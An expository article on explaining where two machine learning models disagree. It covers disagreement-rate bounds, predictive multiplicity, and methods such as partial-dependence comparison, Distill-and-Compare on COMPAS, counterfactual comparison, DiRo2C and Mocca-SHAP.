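# Explaining where two machine learning models disagree: merged outputs and the choice of difference function

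## Two models, one set of inputs, and three ways to compare them

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using a rule fitted to data rather than written by a person. A spam filter maps an email to "spam" or "not spam", a credit model maps an application to a risk score, and a language model maps a question to an answer. Organisations often have two models for the same job, such as last year's version and its replacement, or a large model and a cheaper one that might do as well. People usually compare them by accuracy, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. A further task is to explain where the two disagree by describing the inputs on which their outputs differ, in terms a person can understand, such as "applicants with a short credit history" or "sentences that contain a negation".

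The people whom these models sort have a stake in the answer. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, describe lenders who update a risk model and then refuse applicants whom the old model would have approved, even though the new one is more accurate on average. The conflict can arise without any update. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the case of two equally accurate models, one of which denies a loan that the other would grant. The general phenomenon goes by the name of predictive multiplicity, and the Rashomon set is the collection of models whose accuracy comes within a small margin of the best. (The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.)

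### What two accuracy scores leave open

Write err(A) and err(B) for the error rates of the two models, and dis(A, B) for their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different labels. Two short arguments tie these together:

- Where the labels differ, at least one of them is wrong. So dis(A, B) ≤ err(A) + err(B).
- Where exactly one model is wrong, the labels differ, and the model with more errors must err alone at least as often as its surplus. So dis(A, B) ≥ |err(A) − err(B)|.

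Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the upper bound in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* and credit a similar result to work from 2004. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give both bounds in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, with the upper one capped at 1, the largest possible rate. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy. The models disagree on 1% of inputs if the second gets right everything the first did plus another 1%, and on 19% if they never err on the same input.

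As long as the two error rates sum to less than one, the gap between the bounds is twice the smaller error rate. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, while two that are each 70% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60%. With only two possible labels, the disagreement rate is exactly the sum of the error rates minus twice the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. The accuracy scores alone don't determine that share.

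Real pairs fall throughout the interval. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A variant of the small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239 correctly. Yet exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions, over 37% of the set, so they disagreed on at least that many. The totals imply that both models failed on another 1,436 questions, where they may have chosen different wrong answers, but the records show only whether each answer was correct. The questions that only one model got right cluster by task. The Phi model scored 92.0% on the order of adjectives, against 56.0% for DeepSeek, but 21.6% on geometric shapes, against 55.6%.

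In the same data, two models disagreed on every one of 250 yes-or-no puzzles. BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer is "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their accuracies were nonetheless close to each other and to chance, at 48.8% for BgGPT and 51.2% for Hebrew-Gemma.

The rate of disagreement between similarly accurate models varies widely. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared language models on the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro and found that pairs of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of them. For models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that use tabular data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to predict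 whether the people released will return. They report that similarly accurate models can agree far more than they would in the worst case. All their models are linear scores with whole-number weights and share constraints on how the features may affect the score, which probably increases agreement. Disagreement between a new pair of models still has to be measured, because neither result can be assumed to apply to it.

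Yang and Wang go further and read the disagreement as a sign that the models represent and reason about information in systematically different ways. Their evidence is that every model received the same prompts and answered without random sampling. This rules out noise in answering, but the disagreement could still come from randomness in training, and an older experiment suggests how large that effect can be. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained one image classifier five times on the same photographs, changing only the random elements of training. Accuracy stayed near 91.7%, but the copies disagreed with one another on about 8% of test images. When the researchers fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, and trained on CPUs, accuracy was the same to within a tenth of a point and disagreement fell to zero. With the same controls on GPUs, disagreement was still 3.7%, because GPUs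 do not repeat their calculations exactly. So equally accurate models can behave identically or quite differently, and the difference need not reflect anything one model has learned and the other has not.

The location of errors can matter more than their number. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raises the risk of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their regression, and had three artificial annotators mark the events. One annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the events among treated patients and almost none among the rest, and the estimated effect was 0.37. Another was 93.8% accurate but missed events mostly among the untreated, and the estimate was 1.43. The third was only 85% accurate but made its mistakes at random, and the estimate was 0.62, closer to the truth than the other two. The simulation was designed to show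 this effect, but Yang and Wang also found a milder version in real data. When eight language models graded pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the grader, compared with 0.44 using the original human scores.

### A model as a function, and three ways to compare two

A disagreement rate improves on a pair of accuracy scores, but it still averages over the inputs. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) offers a framework that considers each input separately. It treats a model as a function from inputs to meanings. For an image classifier, the inputs are pictures and the meanings are classes; for a sarcasm detector, the inputs are sentences and the meanings are labels or scores. The paper calls such a way of interpreting inputs a "perspective" and whoever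 or whatever holds it the "bearer". The bearer can also be a person, such as an annotator who sorts tweets into sarcastic and not sarcastic.

The framework assumes no access to the inside of the function. An analyst has a list of inputs, the output for each, and, if several models or people produced the outputs, a record of which one produced each. This discards information when a network's weights are public, but it lets the same methods work on people and on commercial models behind a web interface.

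Blandfort and colleagues distinguish three ways to compare two such functions. One is to study A and B separately and then compare the findings, which shows how the link between inputs and outputs differs between the models. They observe that most papers at the time on differences between machine learning models used this approach, and it takes little extra work when someone wants to understand each model anyway.

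Alternatively, the analyst can combine the two models' outputs on each input into a single value that measures how they differ, then study how the input's features relate to that value. This requires both models' outputs on the same inputs, whereas studying the models separately does not.

The third way is to fit a single model to the outputs of both models, with an extra input recording which model produced each output. The analyst can then examine how much the output depends on that input. A simple version is analysis of variance, a classical test of whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. A more elaborate version is a neural network that receives the sentence and a code for model A or B.

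Sample-by-sample combination uses a difference function d, which takes the two models' outputs on an input x and returns a value d(A(x), B(x)), called the merged output on x. If d returns 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, the merged outputs mark the disagreements. If d subtracts B's score from A's, they also show the size and direction of the difference. d need not be a distance in the mathematical sense, since subtraction can give negative numbers and changes sign when the models are swapped. Blandfort and colleagues treat the full list of merged outputs as a new perspective in its own right. This is useful in practice because any method that explains one model from its inputs and outputs can then be applied to the difference between two.

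Blandfort and colleagues remark that accuracy is already a merged output, with the true labels in place of the second model. Here d returns 1 where the classifier's label equals the true one, and accuracy is the average of d over all inputs. Precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, is the average of the same d over only the inputs that the classifier marked positive. Recall, the share of truly positive inputs that the classifier finds, is the average of d over the truly positive inputs.

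The bounds on the disagreement rate are an instance of the triangle inequality. Among A's labels, B's labels and the true labels, the number of inputs on which any two lists differ is at most the sum of the numbers on which each differs from the third. Accuracy falls short as an explanation only because it averages over the inputs too soon. With the full list of per-input values, we can still look up which inputs produced which values.

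### Eight sentences

In a small invented example, two sarcasm detectors, A and B, each give a sentence a score between 0 and 1 and label it sarcastic when the score is above 0.5. The test set has eight sentences: two contain a negation, two are questions, two contain an emoji, and two are plain. Only the negation and question pairs are truly sarcastic.

| Sentence | A's score | B's score | A's label | B's label | True label |
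|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | sarcastic | not sarcastic | sarcastic |
| Negation 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | not sarcastic | sarcastic | sarcastic |
| Question 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | sarcastic | sarcastic | sarcastic |
| Question 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | sarcastic | sarcastic | sarcastic |
| Emoji 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | not sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
| Emoji 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | not sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
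| Plain 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | not sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
| Plain 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | not sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |

Each detector makes one error on the eight sentences, A on the second negation and B on the first, so both have an accuracy of 7/8. Both also have a precision of 1, since all three sentences that each one flags are sarcastic, and a recall of 3/4. A buyer who saw only these scores would have no reason to prefer either detector and could not tell that they disagree on two of the eight sentences. The bounds allow disagreement between 0 and 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and it reaches the maximum here because the two errors fall on different sentences.

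The detectors' labels differ only on the negation pair. Their scores differ most on the questions, by 0.35, even though the labels agree there. Which pair counts as the main difference therefore depends on the choice of d.

### Describing a function that is only a list

A reader can find the pattern in eight rows by eye, but with eight million rows and forty features, the reader needs a summary of the function, whether it is A, B or the merged output. Two kinds of summary are common in this field.

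A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complicated one. The usual choice is a small decision tree, a sequence of tests on the features that ends in a prediction. For detector A, a tree could use the single test "is it a question?" and predict "sarcastic" for yes and "not sarcastic" for no. This tree reproduces A's label on seven of the eight sentences, missing only the first negation, so its fidelity to A on this set is seven in eight. In practice, analysts measure fidelity on inputs kept out of the tree's training, because a tree can memorise its training examples. Fidelity differs from accuracy because it measures agreement with the original model, even where that model is wrong.

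An attribution instead explains one output at a time by dividing it among the features of the input. For example, a heatmap can colour the parts of a photograph by their relevance to the label "dog". For tabular data, a common rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed. SHAP is a common implementation. Suppose a detector scores a sentence at 0.20 when neither of two features is known, 0.60 when it knows only that the sentence is a question, 0.30 when it knows only that the sentence contains a negation, and 0.90 when it knows both. The question feature adds 0.40 if it is revealed first and 0.60 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. The negation feature adds 0.10 if first and 0.30 if second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.70, which is the full rise from 0.20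 to 0.90.

Blandfort and colleagues warn that it is unclear which properties of the original function carry over to a surrogate trained on its inputs and outputs. This concern applies to every method that uses surrogates. They give the example of an image network trained on large numbers of human labels, which can match people's answers on ordinary photographs but still react to small disturbances that no person would notice.

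## The first approach: explain each model, then compare the explanations

Explaining two models separately and then comparing the explanations is often the comparison method that takes the least extra work, because people tend to want the individual explanations anyway. A bank that replaces its credit model has to explain the new model's decisions whether or not it compares them with the old one's. Existing tools also work unchanged. Biecek (2018), who presented DALEX, a software package for explaining models, stresses that users can apply its explanations directly to two or more models. Separate explanations also show how each model works, including what the two have in common, which a description of only the difference would leave out.

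Separate explanations can also reveal differences that don't show up in predictions on a test set. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, consider a model whose owners adapt it to new data while keeping it as close as possible to the old version. The two versions may then disagree on only a few inputs, and those inputs may have nothing meaningful in common. The versions may even agree on every test case while relying on different rules, so they could still disagree on a new case. Artelt and colleagues call the points of disagreement a reasonable place to start, but they think comparing the reasons behind the predictions is more useful.

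### Feature curves side by side

A partial-dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the curve for age in a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, an analyst sets every passenger's age to 5, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other ages. For feature j at value z, the height of the curve is

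(1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to z),

where f is the model and the sum runs over the n inputs.

In *Partial-dependence Profiles*, a chapter of their textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), Biecek and Burzykowski draw the curves of two models in one plot. On the Titanic data, they compare a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Both models predict better odds of survival for younger passengers, but the forest's curve is flatter, and the curves differ most for the youngest. Biecek and Burzykowski expect this because forests pull predictions towards the average.

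In their second example, a forest predicts apartment prices, and its curve for construction year is U-shaped, with the highest prices for very new and very old buildings. A linear regression can only fit a straight line to construction year, so a suitable transformation of that variable might improve it. In R-bloggers' *DALEX Stories* (2018), a linear model and a forest for Warsaw apartments have exactly the same validation error, but construction year is important in the forest and not in the linear model.

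Because the curve is an average, it can hide a difference between the models. Suppose model A's score rises with age from 0.2 to 0.8 for women and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for men, while model B gives everyone 0.5. With equal numbers of women and men, both curves are flat at 0.5, although the models' scores differ by 0.3 for the youngest and the oldest. Separate curves for women and men would show this difference. Another option is to plot how one person's prediction changes with a single feature, which *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of the same textbook, recommends for comparing models.

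Curves can also differ a lot when predictions differ only a little. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed an example that they call the Rashomon quartet. The target is y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus random noise. A third feature, x₃, plays no part in the formula, but every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, so x₃ still carries information about y. By tuning the data and the random seeds, the researchers obtained four models that each explain 72.9% of the variance in the test data, with a root-mean-square error of 0.354. The models nonetheless use the features differently:

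| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | strongest, straight line | less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | slightly negative, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | the only feature it uses, flat at both extremes | unused | unused |
| Random forest | about twice as strong as each of the others | positive | positive |
| Neural network | as important as x₂ | as important as x₁ | changes direction |

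The researchers resampled the data to see how much the curves vary, and the resulting intervals hardly overlapped. The differences between the curves are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

But the predictions can't be very far apart. The noise has a standard deviation of one third, so even a model that matched the formula exactly would have an error of about 0.333. An error of 0.354 puts each model's predictions about √(0.354² − 0.333²) ≈ 0.12 from the formula's value, again in root-mean-square terms. Any two models' predictions are therefore within about 0.24 of each other, on a target whose standard deviation is about 0.68. The curves can diverge further because partial dependence changes one feature and holds the others fixed. When features are this strongly correlated, the average includes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a high x₁ with a low x₃. Biecek and Burzykowski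 warn that the curves can mislead in such cases.

With a single feature the problem disappears, because each curve is the model itself and the gap between the curves is exactly the gap between the predictions. Biecek and colleagues also give a one-feature example, in which the line 1.27x and a step function that jumps from −0.73 to 0.73 at zero approximate the same target equally well on the interval from −1 to 1. Just above zero the step function is higher by almost 0.73, and at x = 1 the line is higher by 0.54.

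SHAP values allow a similar comparison for one input. The analyst lists how much each feature adds to each model's score, then reads the two lists side by side or subtracts one from the other. Subtraction works because the difference between the two models' exact Shapley values equals the Shapley values for the difference in their scores.

### Distill and compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a stricter version for auditing risk scores that outsiders cannot query. The auditor has only a table of people with some of their features, the scores they received and what later happened to them. The main case is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, in data that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a US county through a public records request. The second "model" in the comparison is reality, just as it is when someone computes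 accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the score rises in a straight line with the observed risk, and transform it if it does not. The Chicago Police's score for involvement in shootings, for example, is nearly flat below 350 and then bends sharply upwards.
2. Train a readable "mimic model" to predict the score from the features.
3. Train an "outcome model" of the same type, on the same people and features, to predict what actually happened.
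4. Subtract the outcome model's curve for each feature from the mimic's, and put a 95% confidence interval around the difference.

The last step works because both models are additive. Each has the form h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …, with extra terms for pairs of features if needed, so the two models have matching terms. If the mimic's curve adds 0.4 to the risk at some age and the outcome model's curve adds 0.1, the black-box score assigns 0.3 more risk to that age than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to compare two decision trees, forests or neural networks in this way.

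The intervals come from retraining both models on many different splits of the data. The variance of the difference is Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o), where s and o are the heights of the two curves. Training both models on the same people lowers this variance because quirks of the sample that push both curves the same way cancel out. Each interval covers only one point, so an analyst who scans a whole curve may still find an occasional gap by chance.

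The researchers first tested the method on scores whose workings they knew. A published score for weapon possession in police stops adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic recovered these weights and gave the remaining features zero weight. The Chicago data contained eight features that the police said they used and eight that they said they did not. The mimic gave weight only to the features the police said they used.

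For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of prior offences and on ages from 20 to 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic predicted low risk, whereas the outcome model estimated that risk was highest. They also disagreed above 70. The mimic assigned more risk than the outcome model to African Americans and women, and less to white defendants and men. Some of these findings rest on few people, since only 3% of the sample were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues add that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination.

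A larger worry is that the mimic reproduced COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A more flexible random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which suggests that the data lack features COMPAS uses. A separate test supports this. If a missing feature matters to both the score and the outcome, the two fitted models' errors should be positively correlated, and for COMPAS the correlation was small but positive, at 0.10 to 0.13. The curve for race may therefore reflect a missing feature that is correlated with race. The curve is better evidence that COMPAS scores differ by race, after allowing for the recorded features, than that COMPAS uses race.

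### Two counterfactuals for one input

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that flips a model's prediction, such as the extra income that would have got a rejected applicant the loan. Artelt and colleagues take an input that both models classify correctly and find this change for each model, giving δ_A and δ_B. Subtracting them feature by feature shows where the models' requirements differ. To summarise the size of the difference in one number, they propose either the Euclidean distance ‖δ_A − δ_B‖ or the cosine of the angle between the changes, δ_A·δ_B / (‖δ_A‖ ‖δ_B‖).

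These two measures can rank inputs differently. In an invented example, two rejected applicants need the following changes, in standardised units of income and debt:

| Applicant | Change under A | Change under B | Euclidean distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | income +1 | income +3 | 2.00 | 0° |
| Q | income +1 | debt −1 | 1.41 | 90° |

The models differ more on P when measured by distance, but only on Q when measured by angle. Artelt and colleagues see an advantage in the angle because they find it more interesting when different features have to change than when the same features have to change slightly more. P might reasonably prefer the distance, since P needs three times the rise in income under model B. The angle ignores the overall length of the changes but, like the distance, it depends on how the features are scaled relative to one another.

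For linear models, the smallest change is perpendicular to the decision boundary. The angle between the two changes is then the angle between the models' weight vectors, which is the same for every input on which the models agree. This angle measures how different the models are but cannot rank those inputs, so at least one of the models in the example must be nonlinear. The cosine also jumps at a decision boundary, because the smallest change reverses direction there. Artelt and colleagues smooth the jump by adding a small constant to the denominator.

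In two experiments, the researchers planted a difference and checked whether the counterfactuals revealed it. In the first, a classifier could separate one batch of artificial data with a single feature but needed a second feature for the next batch. The counterfactuals from before and after adaptation differed mainly in that second feature. In the other experiment, the researchers used 506 records of Boston house prices. They fitted a linear regression to the records with low values of NOX, a measure of air pollution, and then refitted it to all the records. The counterfactuals for the two versions differed almost only in NOX. A third test, on smartphone data from people walking and climbing stairs, gave plausible but noisier results, and the researchers had no correct answer to check them against.

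Comparing the two counterfactuals takes almost no computation, but finding the smallest change can take a lot for complex models. When a model's score is differentiable, its gradient gives an approximate direction for the change, which is enough to compute the angle.

### When a gap between explanations misleads

Blandfort and colleagues illustrate a basic weakness of this approach with two people's tastes in images. One analysis finds that user A likes 70% of images with nudity and explosions, and another finds that user B likes 60% of images with explosions. It is hard to tell from these rules how the users differ, and they may not differ at all. Suppose both users like 70% of images with nudity and explosions and 50% of images with explosions but no nudity, and half of the explosion images contain nudity. Each user then likes 60% of explosion images overall, so both rules are true of both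 users.

The remedy is to apply the same conditions to both, by working out how often A likes explosions in general and how often B likes the combination. Distill-and-compare does this automatically, because both fitted models have a curve for every feature. The remedy doesn't help when there are too few data to explain either function alone. Blandfort and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which might have only five ratings per user.

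Two explanations can also differ because of the methods that produced them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied cases in which different methods explain the same prediction of the same model. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen such explanations disagree, for instance on which features matter most or on whether a feature raises or lowers the score. In 86% of the answers in a further study with 24 data scientists, the participants either chose between the explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as favouring a particular method, or did not know how to choose. Comparing a SHAP explanation of model A with another method's explanation of model B therefore shows little about how the models differ.

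Using one method for both is therefore a minimum, but it does not make the comparison neutral. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five types of model on 24 tabular datasets. Three of them, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, use boosting, which adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The others were a random forest and a logistic regression. Thackshanaramana kept only the test inputs on which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total, and compared how the SHAP values ranked the features. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The averages over 93,510 comparisons were:

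| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted-tree models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosted-tree model | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and any of the tree models | 0.40 to 0.43 |

For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost and logistic regression predicted to be high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the XGBoost model and age in the logistic regression model. In census data on income, the models' three most important features differed for 199 of 200 people for whom they made the same prediction. Sex was consistently among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor looking for discrimination could reach a different conclusion depending on the model.

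The proposed cause is that linear models and trees can represent different relationships. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, regardless of the other features. A tree can learn that education raises the prediction only for people with experience, so its SHAP value for education depends on experience too.

This probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence that the family *determines* the explanation is weaker than the title implies. In a controlled test with identical training data, XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost involves no random sampling by default, so the different seeds probably produced the same model each time. Neural networks also fit the account poorly. Agreement between two neural networks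 was only 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this as a limitation. The SHAP values for trees and logistic regression were also computed with different algorithms. With LIME, which fits a small linear model around each input, the average gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

The study shows that models can agree on a label while their explanations differ widely. But it matched only labels, and SHAP values divide up a score, so the models' outputs may still have differed. If XGBoost scores a defendant at 0.95 and logistic regression scores the same defendant at 0.55, both label the defendant high-risk, but their SHAP values divide up different scores. If two models gave the same score on every possible input, their exact Shapley values would be identical, provided the analyst computed them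 in the same way. A gap between such values therefore points to a difference between the two functions. That difference may be in scores on the same side of the threshold, or in scores for combinations of features that SHAP evaluates but that never occur in the data. To find out whether it affects predictions on real inputs, the analyst has to compare the outputs themselves.

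## The second approach: merge the outputs on each input and explain the result

Merging reverses the order of work: the analyst compares the outputs first and explains the result afterwards. The recipe has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run both models on every input in the set.
3. Apply a difference function d to each pair of outputs.
4. Train a readable difference model, usually a small decision tree, to predict the merged output from the input's features.
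5. Check the difference model's fidelity on inputs that played no part in its training.
6. Read off the difference regions. In a tree, every path that ends in "differ" gives a rule for one region.

In the eight-sentence example, the detectors' labels differ only on the two negations. When d records only whether the labels match, a tree with the single test "does it contain a negation?" reproduces all eight merged outputs. If d returned the pair of labels instead, this tree would not be enough, because detector A flags one negation, detector B flags the other, and no feature in the table separates the two.

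The procedure doesn't use true labels, so a lender can run it on last week's applications, years before anyone knows which applicants will repay. For the same reason, the resulting rules cannot show which model is right.

### How the choice of inputs limits what can be found

A difference model can only learn about regions that contain inputs. Suppose a bank replaces its credit model and wants to know what has changed. The old model's training data may include few customers of a kind that only recently began to apply, and the update may affect these customers most. The new model's data may lack groups that have stopped applying. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, pool the training data of both models, assuming that the interesting differences lie where data occur. Generating artificial inputs instead can fill gaps in the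 records, but it can also combine features in ways that no real applicant does.

*Recognition of Differences between two Binary Black Box Classifiers to create Explanations* (Staufer, 2021) compares several of these options on an artificial task with two features, x₁ and x₂. Classifier A gives label 1 to every point to the right of a vertical line near x₁ = −8.5. Classifier B's line has three pieces, at roughly x₁ = −200 in the top strip, 150 in the middle and 0 at the bottom. The classifiers therefore disagree in two wide regions and one narrow sliver. A tree trained on the merged labels of the 300 original points missed the sliver, probably because no points lay in it, and misplaced a boundary in the middle region. A tree trained on random artificial points captured all three regions.

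Random points can cover a plane, but real tables have more than two columns. Staufer also used three real datasets with 12 to 16 features each. For trees trained on random points, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with disagreement as the positive label) was 0.58 on census incomes, 0.15 on bank marketing and 0.52 on credit approval. Trees trained on the real records did about as badly.

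### DiRo2C: generating inputs around one case

Staufer's own method, DiRo2C, concentrates the artificial inputs around one chosen input x, such as an applicant who wants to know why the new model treats them differently. It adapts a genetic algorithm from LORE, a method that explains single predictions of a single model. The algorithm starts from copies of x, swaps feature values between them, changes some values at random and keeps the candidates with the highest fitness. After ten rounds it stops. To find disagreements near x, DiRo2C gives a candidate z the fitness

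[A(z) ≠ B(z)] + (1 − dist(x, z)) − [z = x],

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and dist is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term rewards disagreement, the second rewards closeness to x, and the third penalises exact copies of x. A second run with = in place of ≠ produces nearby inputs on which the models agree. DiRo2C then trains a decision tree to tell the two groups apart.

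An earlier version ran LORE on each model separately and pooled the results. This produced many inputs on both sides of each model's boundary, but few on which the models differed. For one person in the census data, the models disagreed on only 32 of 2,191 generated inputs. Once the fitness function compared the two models directly, they disagreed on about half of the inputs generated, before the program deleted duplicates.

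The average F1 score then rose from 0.70 to 0.98 on the census data, from 0.71 to 0.99 on bank marketing and from 0.91 to 0.98 on credit approval. Staufer concludes that the revised method outperforms all the alternatives. But these scores come from cross-validation on inputs that the method itself generated. Separating two equally large groups of points around one applicant is a different task from finding rare disagreements among real applicants, so scores for the two tasks are not comparable.

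Staufer's tests with planted differences are better evidence. In one test, Staufer trained a decision tree to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a second tree on the same records with ten hours added to everyone's working week. The first tree had a threshold at 43.5 hours and the second at 53.5. Staufer then pooled the inputs generated around a number of people and trained one difference tree on them. According to its rule, the two trees disagreed about people who worked between 43.5 and 53.5 hours and had capital losses between 2,226 and 2,365.5, capital gains of at most 7,268.5 and certain family relationships. The range of hours matches the planted shift exactly, and the other conditions show how few people the shift affects.

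As a control, Staufer scrambled the codes for marital status, a feature that the income tree did not use. DiRo2C then generated 11,400 inputs, and the models agreed on all of them.

These income trees were at most six levels deep. When Staufer removed the limit and repeated the ten-hour shift, the difference tree became too large for a person to follow. The two models still differed for one simple reason, but the shift now affected many thresholds, and each one created its own small region of disagreement. A tree also needs many rules to approximate a diagonal boundary, because it has to use a staircase.

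Working around one input can also produce a rule that is too broad and misses other regions where the classifiers disagree. On the artificial two-feature task, the inputs generated around one point led to the rule "x₂ > 93.98 and x₁ ≤ −7.25". This is close to correct for the nearest region but continues past x₁ = −200, where the classifiers agree again, and the tree missed the middle region. Pooling the inputs from four starting points covered all the regions. Each starting point took about a minute, so explaining the differences around 100 people would take more than an hour and a half.

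### Mocca-SHAP and the encoding of the merged label

Maier (2022), in *Explaining the Differences of Decision Boundaries in Trained Classifiers*, kept the idea of a difference classifier but explained it with SHAP values instead of a tree. The method, Mocca-SHAP, first has to settle what the difference classifier's output is. Maier considers three encodings of the merged label:

| Encoding | Possible values | Number of values for two three-class models |
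|---|---|---|
| Binary | "same" or "different" | 2 |
| Full multiclass | every pair of labels | 9 |
| Partial multiclass | "same", or one of the unequal pairs | 7 |

SHAP can use a model's confidence as well as its final label. Maier therefore multiplies the two models' probabilities, giving the pair (i, j) the probability P_A(i) × P_B(j). The encoding's most probable value must match the labels the models actually give.

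With the binary encoding, the merged label can conflict with the merged probabilities. In Maier's example, model A assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three classes, and model B assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both models choose the first class, so the merged label is "same". But multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class and adding the products gives "same" a probability of only 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.37, so "different" has a probability of 0.63.

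The partial encoding can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose A gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The models choose different classes, but the pair they choose has a probability of only 0.36, while the equal pairs add up to 0.48. Maier prefers the full encoding because it never fails in either direction, since the largest product always comes from each model's most probable class.

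The case against the binary encoding is weaker for models with only two classes. If a and b are the probabilities that A and B give to one of the classes, then

P(same) − P(different) = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

This is positive exactly when a and b lie on the same side of 0.5, which is also when the labels match. The binary encoding therefore passes the test for any pair of two-class models. It also passes with more classes if the analyst gives SHAP plain labels, coded as 0 and 1, instead of probabilities. Unlike the binary encoding, the full encoding records which model gave which label, but the analyst has more to read, since two models with k classes produce k² kinds of merged label, and each needs a plot for every feature.

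To keep the explanations manageable, Mocca-SHAP clusters the inputs by their SHAP values, so that inputs in the same group have similar explanations. The clusters form a hierarchy, so the analyst can start from the full set and move down to smaller groups. For each group, the method also searches for a change to a single feature that would flip the merged label of every member. In a two-feature example, model A gave one point label 0 and model B gave it label 1. Lowering x₁ to −203.8 or x₂ to 97.5 made B switch to 0, and raising x₁ to −8.5 made A switch to 1. These three values, all found from one point, mark out a region where the models disagree.

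Maier compared Mocca-SHAP with DiRo2C and a baseline decision tree, trained on the merged labels of the existing data, on five tasks with planted differences. One task used Boston house prices, sorted into three classes. Maier reversed the building-age variable in classifier B's training data, and B disagreed with classifier A on 17 of 246 records. The baseline tree gave high importance to air pollution, which was unrelated to the change. Mocca-SHAP and DiRo2C both picked out age, and Mocca-SHAP's plots also showed that the two classifiers ordered the age groups differently. The baseline's failure is unsurprising, since it had only 17 disagreements to learn from, and these were of three different kinds.

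For classifier C, Maier changed the labels of a cluster of records defined by three features. Both methods identified two of the features but did not highlight the third, the crime rate. Their rules for one kind of disagreement show a typical weakness of each method. Only two real records received the middle price class from A and the lowest from C. DiRo2C learned its rule from generated inputs, and the rule covered neither record. Mocca-SHAP's rule covered both but set limits on ten of the eleven features, so it did little more than list the two records.

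Maier concludes that Mocca-SHAP outperforms the baseline and does about as well as DiRo2C, while taking less time on most tasks. DiRo2C sometimes scored poorly because of an unlucky random start. Mocca-SHAP could not describe differences that were absent from the data, and it needed manual help when the region of disagreement was a ring, because the clustering mixed the ring with the area inside it.

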